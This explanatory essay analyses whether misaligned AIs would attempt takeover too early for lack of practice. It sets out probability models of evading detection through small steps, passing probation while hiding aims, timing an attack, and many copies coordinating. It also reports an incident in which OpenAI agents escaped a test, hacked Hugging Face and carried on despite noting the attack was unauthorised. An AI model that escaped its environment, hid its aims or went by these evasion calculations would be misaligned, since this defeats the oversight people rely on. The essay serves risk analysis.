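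Taking many small steps also gives people many chances to notice. If people notice each step with independent probability p, the chance that they notice none of n steps is (1 − p)^n.

| Number of steps | Unnoticed with a 1% risk per step | Unnoticed with a 0.1% risk per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

So taking smaller steps helps the AI much only if the risk shrinks faster than the size of the step. Suppose one bold move has a 50% chance of discovery, and the AI could divide it into 100 small ones. If the risk shrank in proportion, to 0.5% for each step, the chance of getting through unnoticed would rise only from 50% to 61%. To do much better, the AI would need something like Schelling's threshold, below which people hardly react.

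The risks of detection may not be independent, because the same monitoring system might cover every step, and it either can detect this kind of behaviour or can't. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it can't, and a 10% chance that it can, in which case it catches each step with a probability of 10%. The risk of the first step is still 1%, but the chance of completing 100 steps unnoticed is about 90%, compared with 37% if the risks were independent.

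Evidence of the steps could also build up. An investigator who sees nothing odd in one request for access may see a pattern in fifty, and companies keep records for years. If the risk of being noticed started at 1% and rose by a tenth of a percentage point with every step, the chance of completing 100 steps unnoticed would be about 0.2%. Practice might reduce the risk instead, as the AI learned what people paid attention to.

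The AI wouldn't know which of these situations it was in. Even if it could be sure that nobody had noticed its first 100 steps, the risk of being noticed could still be as high as 3% per step, because at that risk it would have about a 5% chance of taking 100 steps unnoticed. Learning this way would also be slow. At one step a week, 100 steps would take nearly two years, whereas Claudius's shop went through three models in less than a year.

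### Tests and probation

An AI taking small steps can't be sure which of its opportunities are real, because developers can stage chances to misbehave. Schelling similarly suggested that a country that can't guard against every small trespass might set an occasional booby trap at random. If each step had a 1% chance of meeting a trap that the AI couldn't recognise, its chance of completing 100 steps would fall to 37%, even if ordinary monitoring never detected anything.

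AI systems can recognise some tests. In one simulation, Anthropic's model Fable considered withholding a refund for a faulty item because the customer wasn't real. Andon Labs now makes its tests more convincing by copying a business that an AI has actually been running, including its history, and simulating what happens next. When Petersson asked a copy of the San Francisco shop's AI whether it was in a simulation, it answered that it was running a real store. One answer doesn't establish what the model would do in other tests, but an AI that learns on the job gives its developers more material for a believable test as it gains real experience.

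However, a trap works only if the AI does something recognisably wrong. An AI that asked for access it had a legitimate use for would pass the test and might get the access.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that an untrustworthy AI is unlikely to get far, because a system has to perform reliably in less important roles before anyone lets it make important decisions. They see this requirement as a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

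Organisations are not always so careful. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples is the company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect sepsis. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Andon Labs moved from an office vending machine to AI-run shops and cafes within about a year. However, Andon Labs was looking for failures, and the stakes were low.

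A more serious weakness is that a patient AI could pass even a strict probation. Christiano argues that if people give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for any system that wants influence. Probation would remove the robot that steals paperclips, since it can't help giving itself away. But an AI that understood its situation could do excellent work for years, gaining more authority and experience with each promotion.

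Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception of this kind as an engineering problem, which developers can address by examining a model's internal workings, using other AI systems to look for signs of deception, and adding safeguards outside the model. Christiano thinks such defences work only while the defenders understand more than the systems they are watching. He adds that if AI systems do most of the defending, they may come to seek influence too. Current methods for detecting hidden aims are imperfect, so passing probation is good evidence that an AI is competent but much weaker evidence that it is trustworthy.

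A patient AI would also learn less from small steps. To be sure of passing, it would have to avoid testing people's limits, so it would learn mostly how they treat an AI that behaves well. It could learn how they treat one that misbehaves only by risking its good record.

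## Do many copies and many attempts make up for the lack of practice?

A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, all with the same trained weights, and several companies have models of similar ability. If a cautious AI can't risk testing people's limits, a less cautious one might. Takeover looks less like a one-shot project when many AIs could attempt it and only one has to succeed. But having many AIs also makes it more likely that one will act too early and ruin the others' chances.

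### Repeated tries

If each try has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Enough tries can therefore make a weak model look strong. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Monkeys*. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one try at each, and 56% at least once with 250 tries at each. The best single-try system at the time fixed 43%.

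That is a large gain, but the simple formula predicts far more. If the model had had a 15.9% chance of fixing every fault, 250 independent tries would have fixed practically all of them. But the faults varied in difficulty, and the model had little or no chance of fixing many of them. Pythia, an older family of models, solved none of a set of programming-contest problems even with 10,000 tries at each. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the formula gives only an upper limit when the chance of success varies between problems. As a model gets more tries, its success rate levels off at the share of problems it has any chance of solving.

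Takeover is a single problem, and nobody knows whether more attempts would solve it. A 1% chance of success could mean that one attempt in 100 would work. It could also mean a 1% chance that the AI's method works at all, in which case the attempts would all succeed or all fail, and extra attempts would not help. As one of many cases in between, suppose the average chance is 1% and the correlation between attempts is 0.1, where 0 means independent and 1 means they all succeed or fail together. In one of Bay and Yearick's models, at least one of 100 attempts would then succeed about 21% of the time, and at least one of 10,000 only about 47% of the time.

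The average success rate and the correlation between attempts aren't enough to determine whether repeated attempts will eventually succeed. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) describes two sets of attempts, both with an average success rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.1. With enough tries, at least one success becomes certain in the first set, but the chance of one never rises above 53% in the second, because there is a 47% chance that no try can work. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows more generally that results from a few tries at each problem can't determine the success rate over many more tries without assumptions about how difficulty varies, and an AI considering takeover wouldn't have even those few results.

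A thousand instances could instead each write a plan, at little risk, but they would then have to choose the best one. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts at mathematical problems from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The accuracy of the best method for choosing an answer without a checker rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Bay and Yearick explain that a vote among many samples settles on the model's most common answer, so if that answer is wrong, more samples make it more likely to win. A thousand instances might therefore produce a workable takeover plan but vote for a different one.

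### Success before capture

A failed try at a mathematical problem costs only computing time, but people might delete an AI that fails at takeover. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that people catch a failed attempt and end the AI's chances for good. An attempt can succeed, with probability p. It can fail and lead to capture, with probability (1 − p)d. Or it can fail unnoticed, which leaves the AI where it started. Unnoticed failures only postpone the outcome, so the AI's overall chance depends on whether success or capture comes first. Success comes first with probability

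p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Chance of success per attempt | People catch every failure | People catch one failure in five | People catch one failure in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 36% | 92% |

An AI with a 1% chance of success per attempt would have only about a 5% chance overall if people caught one in five of its failures and stopped it the first time they caught one. It would make about five attempts on average, far fewer than 100. To reach even odds, it would have to get away with 99% of its failures.

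Repetition helps most at the stages where failures look like ordinary crime, because d is low there. In an open bid for power, d is close to 1, so the AI's overall chance of success is barely better than its chance on a single attempt.

An AI could try to avoid being caught between attempts by having 100 instances act at the same moment. If each had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed 63% of the time. But instances following the same plan would probably share its faults. One success might also be worth little, because an AI that gained control of one ministry while people shut down the other 99 instances would still be far from taking over.

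### The first to strike

Having many independent plotters creates a different problem, which *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (titotal, 2024) illustrates with a simulation. The title refers to a well-known staged video-game clip in which a player named Leeroy Jenkins charges at a group of monsters while his team is still planning the attack, and gets everyone killed.

In titotal's model, 1,000 AIs are secretly plotting to take over. Each estimates how many years of preparation it needs for, say, an 80% chance of victory, and attacks when that time is up. The estimates average ten years, which is the correct answer, with a standard deviation of two years, so about two-thirds fall between eight and twelve. But the AI with the lowest estimate attacks first, most often after about 3.8 years.

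This happens because the first attack depends on the lowest of many estimates. In a normal distribution, about one estimate in 1,000 falls more than 3.1 standard deviations below the average, which here means below 10 − 3.1 × 2 = 3.8. Adding more AIs makes it more likely that at least one is far too optimistic, even though none of them gets worse at estimating.

With ten AIs, the first attack most often comes at 7.5 years, and it is still almost never late enough. With three, titotal sees a decent chance that the first attack is on time and an equally good chance that it is at least four years early. (The exact chances in this set-up are about 12.5% and 7%.)

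In another version, developers release the AIs one after another over five years. Later AIs are more capable, so the preparation they need falls from ten years to one, and the standard deviation of their estimates falls from three years to one. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack comes after 1.7 years and is 7.6 years premature. An early AI usually misjudges its readiness and attacks before the most capable ones are released.

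The plotters win in one version, where the releases are spread over 50 years. The preparation needed falls from 100 years to one, and the standard deviation falls from ten years to 0.1. Even the most overconfident early AIs expect to need many decades, so they are still preparing when a much better AI arrives, correctly judges that it needs about a year, and attacks first. If the early AIs need 70 years instead of 100, the first attack is premature again. According to titotal, the plotters win only if capabilities improve quickly and the early errors aren't too large.

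titotal presents all these numbers as illustrations, and the model leaves out some things that would help the plotters. None of the AIs revises its estimate, though one that had planned on three years could take stock in the third year and see that it wasn't ready. Attacking early doesn't guarantee failure either. An AI that attacks after 7.5 years has less than the 80% chance it wanted, but the model doesn't say how much less.

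The AIs might also refuse to act until they were almost certain of winning. titotal replies that all of them would have to be that cautious, and that none can wait forever. A weak AI may be especially desperate, since a better model will soon replace it.

A lack of practice makes this worse, because practice would make the estimates more accurate. If the standard deviation in the first version were six months instead of two years, the first of the 1,000 AIs would attack after about 8.5 years.

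### Shared errors

The simulation also assumes that each AI makes its own mistakes. A thousand instances of one model, given the same information, might all make nearly the same one. If they all thought they needed nine years, the first attack would come at nine years, just as it would with a single AI. The following table keeps titotal's numbers for 1,000 AIs but lets their errors overlap:

| Correlation between the AIs' errors | Typical time of the first attack | Chance that it comes after at least ten years |
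| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.8 years | practically none |
| 0.5 | 5.5 years | 0.1% |
| 0.77 | 7 years | 4% |
| 1 | 10 years | 50% |

Real models do have many errors in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance with three wrong options. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. If that continues, the effect titotal describes should weaken as AI improves.

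The 0.77 in the table is the average correlation between the models' errors in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, for which Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions whose answers were already known. The usual figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Part of the models' correlation is shared luck, because two forecasters who both sensibly give an event a 70% chance will make the same error if it doesn't happen. The models are also old. Still, the result suggests that asking a second company's AI to check a takeover plan would help less than it might seem.

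If the errors overlap completely, everything depends on their direction. Shared pessimism would make all the AIs wait longer than they needed to, while shared optimism would make them all attack too early. The evidence so far points to optimism, at least about coding tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three leading models attempt 100 difficult software tasks. They then asked agents running on the same models how likely each solution was to be correct:

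| Model | Average estimate after seeing the solution | Actual success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

When the agents instead had to predict success before starting work, the three models made the same prediction in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. If AIs were this optimistic about takeover, the first attack would still come too early, though for a different reason than titotal gives.

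### Beliefs that are hard to test

An AI can correct its overconfidence if it finds out when it was wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine contracts for coding tasks, each paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. The models could do half the tasks, so one that accepted every contract would break even on average. All of them overestimated their chances at first. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and began to make a profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost nothing.

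All the models made roughly rational decisions given their estimates, so they lost money mainly because the estimates were too high. A plotter like this could attack too early just by believing its own forecast, without being reckless. Many of the models were averse to risk, though, which would delay an attack. Barkan and colleagues think that poor self-knowledge limits the danger from current models in several scenarios, but that calibration could improve quickly.

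Developers can train for calibration too. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a small model for confidence that matched its results in text-based games, and the model learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail. It did not become clearly better at telling which of several attempts at the same task would fail. Such training works only where there are results to train on.

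General overconfidence is easy to correct. An AI that succeeds half as often as it expects can halve its estimates. Some writers on AI risk therefore doubt that an AI capable enough to threaten the world would stay overconfident for long.

In 2023, Peter McCluskey expected AIs to be well calibrated about things they could easily test, but saw nothing that would make an early AI well calibrated about new kinds of interaction with people. He thought such an AI might be better than Google or the US government at manipulating public opinion, where it would get decent feedback, but would probably find war harder, because war requires an understanding of cause and effect that is hard to test.

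McCluskey also expected AIs to vary widely in how well they judged their own abilities. This suggested to him that before any AI could take over, one would wrongly believe it could. He put the chance of something like this at over 10%, assuming no sudden leap in capability, several competing AIs, and AIs not much more cautious than people.

His distinction fits the experiments, in which models improved when they learned the results of earlier tasks. It also explains why halving the estimates wouldn't be enough. An AI can check how overconfident it is about coding, but it can't tell whether its estimate for takeover is too high by a factor of 2 or 50. Errors may also be larger on harder tasks. In *Blind Spots* (2026), every model overestimated its chances of success on command-line tasks, by 13 to 41 percentage points. On a harder set of tasks, the models' estimates fell by less than their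 success rates.

An AI's untested belief about its chances could just as easily be too pessimistic, but an AI that wrongly expects to lose won't try. The attempts people see would therefore come disproportionately from AIs that had overestimated their chances.

### The unilateralist's curse

The same pattern can arise among agents who all want the same thing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine 20 countries that could each cool the planet by releasing aerosols. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and goes ahead.

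In their model, each agent's estimate of a project's value equals the true value plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1, so the project is a bad idea, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. A single agent has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the project worthwhile. With four agents, the chance that at least one makes this mistake and goes ahead is about 50%. Copies of a misaligned AI could be in the same position. Even if they all wanted the same outcome and most correctly judged that they should wait, any one could ruin the plan by acting.

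Bostrom and colleagues point out that rational agents can correct for this without communicating. Each should ask what the project would be worth if its own estimate were the most optimistic in the group. In one of their examples, an agent acting alone should go ahead if its estimate is above zero, an agent in a group of two if its estimate is at least 0.54, and an agent in a group of four if its estimate is at least 1. In titotal's first simulation, the same correction would add about six years to every estimate, and the first attack would then come at about ten years.

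To work out the correction, an AI needs to know how many other plotters there are and how much their estimates vary. Both are hard to learn about plotters who are hiding. Instances of one model have an advantage, since each can expect the others to reason as it does. They could also agree on a simple rule, such as leaving the decision to one particular instance. (Bostrom and colleagues' version for people is to let the tallest decide.)

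AIs with different goals have less reason to wait, because a rival might take over first. An alliance could give them a reason to wait, but titotal doubts that one would hold. If even 10% of the AIs were irrational, the rest couldn't rely on the agreement, and any member could gain by betraying it.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks human institutions often contain the problem. A researcher who is too hopeful about a new drug does little harm, because later tests are meant to find its side effects. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, new technologies and weakly regulated areas, where such safeguards are missing.

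Plotters working in secret would have to create their own safeguards, for example by asking other instances to find faults in the plan. That would help somewhat. When Kaddour and colleagues told agents to look for bugs in a solution instead of checking that it was correct, the agents' overconfidence fell by up to 15 percentage points, but they were still overconfident.

### Learning from each other's failures

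Instances can also share what they learn. If one finds that a bank checks a certain kind of payment, it can tell the rest so that they don't make the same mistake. But if people catch an instance, it may be unable to report what went wrong, and the others might know only that it stopped replying. The people who caught it would have its records and could run more copies of the same model to study how it behaves.

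The defenders learn from failed attempts too, sometimes without knowing that an AI was responsible, as when a bank fixes the weakness behind an attempted theft. Suppose p and d both start at 1%, which gives the AI about a 50% chance overall. If d then rises by one percentage point after each failure, the AI's chance falls to about 11%. If p rises just as fast because the instances also learn, the AI's chance returns to slightly over 50%. Repetition therefore helps the AI much less when only the defenders learn, though 11% is still far better than its 1% chance on a single attempt.

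Because all copies of a model share the same weights, catching one plotting gives people good reason to suspect that the others have the same goals. People can test other copies by staging the same opportunity, and the developer can withdraw the model everywhere. The copies therefore share a single supply of attempts, and catching one copy could end the attempts of all of them.

If people catch one model plotting a takeover, different models might still be free to try. Suppose there are ten models, each with a 1% chance of success per attempt, and people catch one failure in five. Each model then has about a 5% chance of succeeding before it is caught. If catching one doesn't affect the others, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is about 39%. If people respond to the first capture by shutting down or restricting all ten, the chance is only about 5%. The remaining plotters might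 expect this response and attack at once, even if they aren't ready. The real chance depends mainly on how people respond to the first failure they catch, and titotal expects them to respond forcefully.

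## Does the argument give reason to expect warning shots?

If a lack of practice would make an AI's first takeover attempt fail, the attempt might serve as a warning shot, meaning a failed or limited harmful act by an AI that alerts people to the danger while they can still respond. For this to help, an unpractised AI has to try too early, and people have to recognise what they have seen and act on it. The missing rehearsal argument bears directly only on whether the AI tries too early.

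According to *Preparing for a warning shot*, early writing on AI safety often assumed that the situation would go from seeming fine to being beyond recovery with no useful warning. That looks less likely now that AI is improving gradually and is much better at some things than others. An AI that is excellent at hacking but poor at judging people might well attempt something it can't finish.

### Acting now or waiting

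A misaligned AI that wants power has to choose between trying now and waiting for a better chance. Let p0 be its chance of success now, p1 its chance later, and r the chance that people replace or discover it in the meantime. If it waits, its overall chance is (1 − r)p1, because it has to survive before it can try. Waiting is better when

(1 − r)p1 > p0

or, rearranged, when r is below 1 − p0/p1. With a 30% chance now and an 80% chance later, the AI should wait unless r is above 62.5%.

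An AI that knows it lacks practice will lower its estimate of p0. If it expects to gain experience while it waits, it will lower p1 by less, so waiting becomes more attractive. If it expects to be just as unpractised later, both estimates fall together and the break-even risk may not change at all:

| The AI's view of its chances | Now | Later | Waits if r is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original example | 30% | 80% | 62.5% |
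| Knows it lacks practice and expects to gain some | 10% | 60% | 83% |
| Knows it lacks practice and expects to gain none | 15% | 40% | 62.5% |
| Overestimates its present chances | 70% | 80% | 12.5% |

Suppose the AI in the last row really has a 30% chance of succeeding now. It would attack as soon as it saw more than a one-in-eight risk of being replaced or discovered, and it would fail 70% of the time. Overconfidence in its ability to hide could also make an AI wait too long, because it would underestimate r. People might then find the plot before the AI acted.

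An AI could also try early without misjudging its chances. If it were 90% sure that its developer was about to replace it, waiting would give it only an 8% chance of success, so it would do better to try now with a 30% chance, even though it expected to fail. AI companies release new models every few months, so many AIs could be in this position, unless they expected their successors to share their goals.

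The formula leaves out the option of never trying. In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), Scott Alexander imagines an AI that secretly wants sugar crystals. It could offer to show people what went wrong with its motives in exchange for $1 million to spend on crystals. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests that agreements with early misaligned AIs could help people prevent takeover attempts by later, more dangerous ones. If an AI valued a deal as much as a 40% chance of takeover, it would prefer the deal to trying now with a 30% chance of success. Lack of practice makes a deal more likely, because an AI that doubts its chances should accept less. A confession would also be a better warning than an attack, since nobody would get hurt.

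The argument predicts failed attempts mainly from AIs that are overconfident or running out of time. titotal's simulations suggest that a large group of plotters would probably include an overconfident one, and McCluskey's point about calibration explains why its overconfidence might go uncorrected. But the more dangerous AIs, which judge their inexperience correctly, would stay quiet.

Alexander compares these AIs to sleeper agents. A really smart Soviet sympathiser in the United States would spend years getting into the CIA rather than shout slogans in the town square or bomb the nearest base. In Alexander's pessimistic case, people who wait for such AIs to fail obviously "will wait in vain".

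So a lack of warning shots would prove little. Suppose people initially see a 50% chance that the leading AIs are secretly misaligned, and think misaligned AIs would have had a 20% chance of giving themselves away by now. Seeing no warning shots should then lower their estimate only to 44%. If the chance of giving themselves away were 60%, the estimate should fall to 29%. A lack of warning shots would be stronger evidence once AIs had a fair chance of winning, because more misaligned AIs would be tempted to try, but by then an attempt might succeed.

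### Recognising a failure

*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* discusses events that would show both impressive technical ability and clear misalignment, such as an AI plainly subverting security measures to escape. Weaker versions probably wouldn't convince people. This weakens the hope that inexperience will produce warnings, because the less competent an attempt is, the more it looks like an ordinary fault. A clumsy attempt at fraud, for example, could pass for an innocent mistake like the shopkeeper Claudius's imaginary payment account.

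*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* says that several warning shots have already happened with little effect, because even experts couldn't agree on what was happening. ChatGPT did work as a warning for the essay's author, who credits years of earlier thinking about what such a system would mean. Someone who hadn't done that thinking could have seen the same chatbot and drawn no conclusion.

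titotal accepts that the first attack could be so laughably bad that people let their guard down, since an AI that is poor at judging its chances may also be poor at fighting. titotal thinks this would be a problem only if there were few rogue AIs, because nobody could ignore a series of ever stronger attacks. Alexander was less sure in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*. He could imagine people deciding that one cake-making robot had gone insane in one weird situation and that all the others were surely fine.

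### Acting on it

titotal expects a forceful response even to a fairly small attack. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people, and passengers were still taking their shoes off at airports 20 years later. The Chernobyl disaster held back nuclear power for decades, despite a surprisingly low death toll. In a story that titotal wrote to illustrate the prediction, an AI kills several people while hiding a secret biological laboratory, and another later releases a virus that kills thousands. The major military powers then agree to ban AI development, apart from a few closely monitored systems. titotal also doubts that the public would care whether an AI had killed people through malice or incompetence.

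These examples show that governments can react strongly to a shock, though the airport shoes example shows that the reaction can be poorly aimed.

Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, took the opposite view, using COVID as his test. In early 2021 he had advised people in the effective altruism movement to push governments towards sensible policies on biological risk, which he called a practice run for AI. One aim was a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more infectious or more deadly. Soares thought this should be far easier than restraining AI, because only a handful of researchers wanted to do the work, while enormous economic forces favour rushing ahead with AI. Yet he and his allies had achieved "approximately nothing", even after a pandemic that he says killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars.

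Soares considered two replies. One was that small, imprecise government interventions might be enough for AI, a view he admitted he didn't really understand. The other was that governments listen to senior advisers, and that people who took these risks seriously would be more senior in 20 years. He had some sympathy with this, but doubted that good advisers make much difference. He thought anyone relying on governments to take the risks seriously after a warning shot had to explain why sensible people would have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021.

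A commenter replied that governments had acted sensibly, or at least strongly, on other threats, sometimes before any harm occurred. The examples included the Y2K bug, asteroid tracking, and the American programme to secure Soviet weapons. A defender of Soares answered that AI is a much harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever had. Another commenter pointed out that campaigners normally expect a major reform to take six to ten years, while Soares was judging the results after less than two. A third, who worked in Britain during the pandemic, had found policy easy to influence.

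COVID was also an ambiguous warning about gain-of-function research, because people still disagree about whether research contributed to the outbreak. So the case is better evidence that governments respond badly to unclear warnings than that they ignore clear ones.

Another comment suggested that a warning shot might lead AI companies to slow down without any change in policy. A further comment mentioned a prediction market that gave a 7% chance of some prominent event making mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028.

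### The Hugging Face incident

A real incident in July 2026 can be compared with these predictions. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

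There had been signs of trouble for weeks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team fixed the faults it found, and the tests resumed. The people leading that response didn't understand the significance of what colleagues had seen in May.

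Months before the incident, two employees had also warned executives that nobody was monitoring the tests properly. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that the executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time.

The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face detected an attack and reported it to the police before it knew who was responsible. Hugging Face told the public on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July, which led its investigators to connect the company's models to the attack the next day. OpenAI announced this on 21 July. Axios reports that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also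 broken into some of OpenAI's systems.

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity. Alexander disputes this in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, where he says the agents got everything they wanted and then left.

The models were trying to pass the test, not take over, and they went looking for the answers. The test had 898 problems, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed during the incident. Instances that were supposed to work separately shared what they found, although some refused to take part.

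The incident shows that a warning shot can come from AIs with no apparent interest in taking over. It doesn't confirm that unpractised AIs will attempt takeover too early, because the agents weren't choosing between seizing power now and later.

AI agents broke into a real company over several days without being asked to. This also counts against the idea, in the missing rehearsal argument, that AIs can do only what developers have trained them to do. But the agents had probably had some relevant practice. OpenAI found that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools didn't work, and were sometimes rewarded for it. So a developer can accidentally let an AI practise parts of an attack, even if nobody would deliberately let it rehearse one.

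The agents also made a mistake that fits the earlier evidence about feedback. Many kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had found the right answers. They had read that the test would also check how they had solved each problem, but OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the extra attacks gained them nothing. They could see at once whether a break-in had worked, but they had no such feedback on how OpenAI would mark them.

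### Two readings of the same event

OpenAI described the incident as a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company says it first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue and only later understood that models resorting to misaligned strategies had driven it.

Alexander responded with alarm within days. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, he lists mitigating factors: a hacking test naturally suggests hacking, OpenAI had turned off some safeguards, and it may have set up the test environment badly. But he rejects the defence that the AI was only doing what it was told. In a famous thought experiment, an AI ordered to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into paperclips, and it too is only doing what it was told. Alexander regards the incident as a perfect example of an AI pursuing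 success at its task in ways nobody intended. He asks whether a smarter version would have covered its tracks, or resisted if OpenAI had tried to turn it off before it finished.

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks there was no rogue agent. The test measures how well AI can break into systems, and he says the software around the model carried out a quirky but rational plan. He calls the idea that such a system could have malicious intent nonsensical, and blames OpenAI for being careless in its race with Anthropic. He cites Financial Times reporting that OpenAI had received warnings of a "breakaway hacking incident", and that its staff were unsurprised when one happened.

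These readings differ in tone, but neither requires the AI to be malicious, and both treat the incident as predictable. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, likewise wrote that AI developers had long expected something like this.

Newport is right that ordinary precautions would have helped a great deal. OpenAI later found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure in the set-up it uses for ChatGPT. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. But carelessness only explains why OpenAI failed to stop the models, not why they attacked in the first place. Some of the agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and carried on anyway. This is a problem for a company that wants to give AI more independence,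 whether or not anyone calls the behaviour "rogue".

However, the incident doesn't show that existing alignment methods fail. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, whom Alexander quotes in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, suspected that OpenAI hadn't applied those methods to some of the models involved.

Other people drew different lessons. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* collected replies from social media users who thought that the attack was a marketing stunt, or that a system with no agency was nothing to worry about. Alexander criticised the economist Tyler Cowen for being reassured by how little damage this first case did. He compared this to a patient with newly diagnosed early cancer relaxing because the first symptom is only a mild cough. titotal had worried about this false security, though here the attack had succeeded. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues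 (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, think that words like "rogue" distract investigators from the decisions of OpenAI's managers and could help the company's defence.

So recognition was partial even after OpenAI had admitted all the essential facts. Earlier incidents had drawn much less attention, and *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists several. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Anthropic's software to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. The following April, the company disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview had got out of a test environment and posted on public web pages without being told to, but the disclosure was deep inside a 244-page document. The essay suggests that the Hugging Face case had more effect partly because the AI companies themselves said that it mattered.

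This makes recognition depend on disclosure. Alexander credits OpenAI with reporting the incident, but wonders whether it confessed because the police were already investigating. If so, there may have been other cases that nobody disclosed. OpenAI's announcement did prompt Anthropic to search its own records, and it found three similar but less serious incidents. Meta disclosed its own case on 6 August.

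### What followed at the companies

Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington the week after the disclosure, pushing for a speedy release of the company's latest model. But OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that new safeguards, including more use of AI to monitor other AI, would add about 20% to the computing cost of parts of training. In late August the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

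It is hard to say how much of this the incident caused. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had underlined the urgency. Eight days later, it said it was strengthening them in response to the incident and, separately, to the capabilities of its forthcoming Astra model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) connects the new rules to Astra, which had come close to a critical level of hacking ability. Altman gave another reason in an interview that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, saying that OpenAI was slowing down because its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

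The incident does seem to have affected Altman himself. He called it the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and said that society might need AI companies to pace their work. Alexander found this odd, since Altman had read the literature on AI risk and should have expected something like it. Altman's reaction only partly fits the account in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, because he had the relevant ideas years earlier and still needed an event to make them feel urgent.

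Around the same time, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Alexander discusses the letter alongside the incident but doesn't say that one led to the other. Either way, mainstream researchers were taking the risk more seriously well before 2028, which the prediction market had considered unlikely. According to Alexander, Soares thought the letter was too little, too late.

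The slowdown was limited. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in time for Epoch AI's October tests, where it was among the leading models, and competitors had no obligation to wait.

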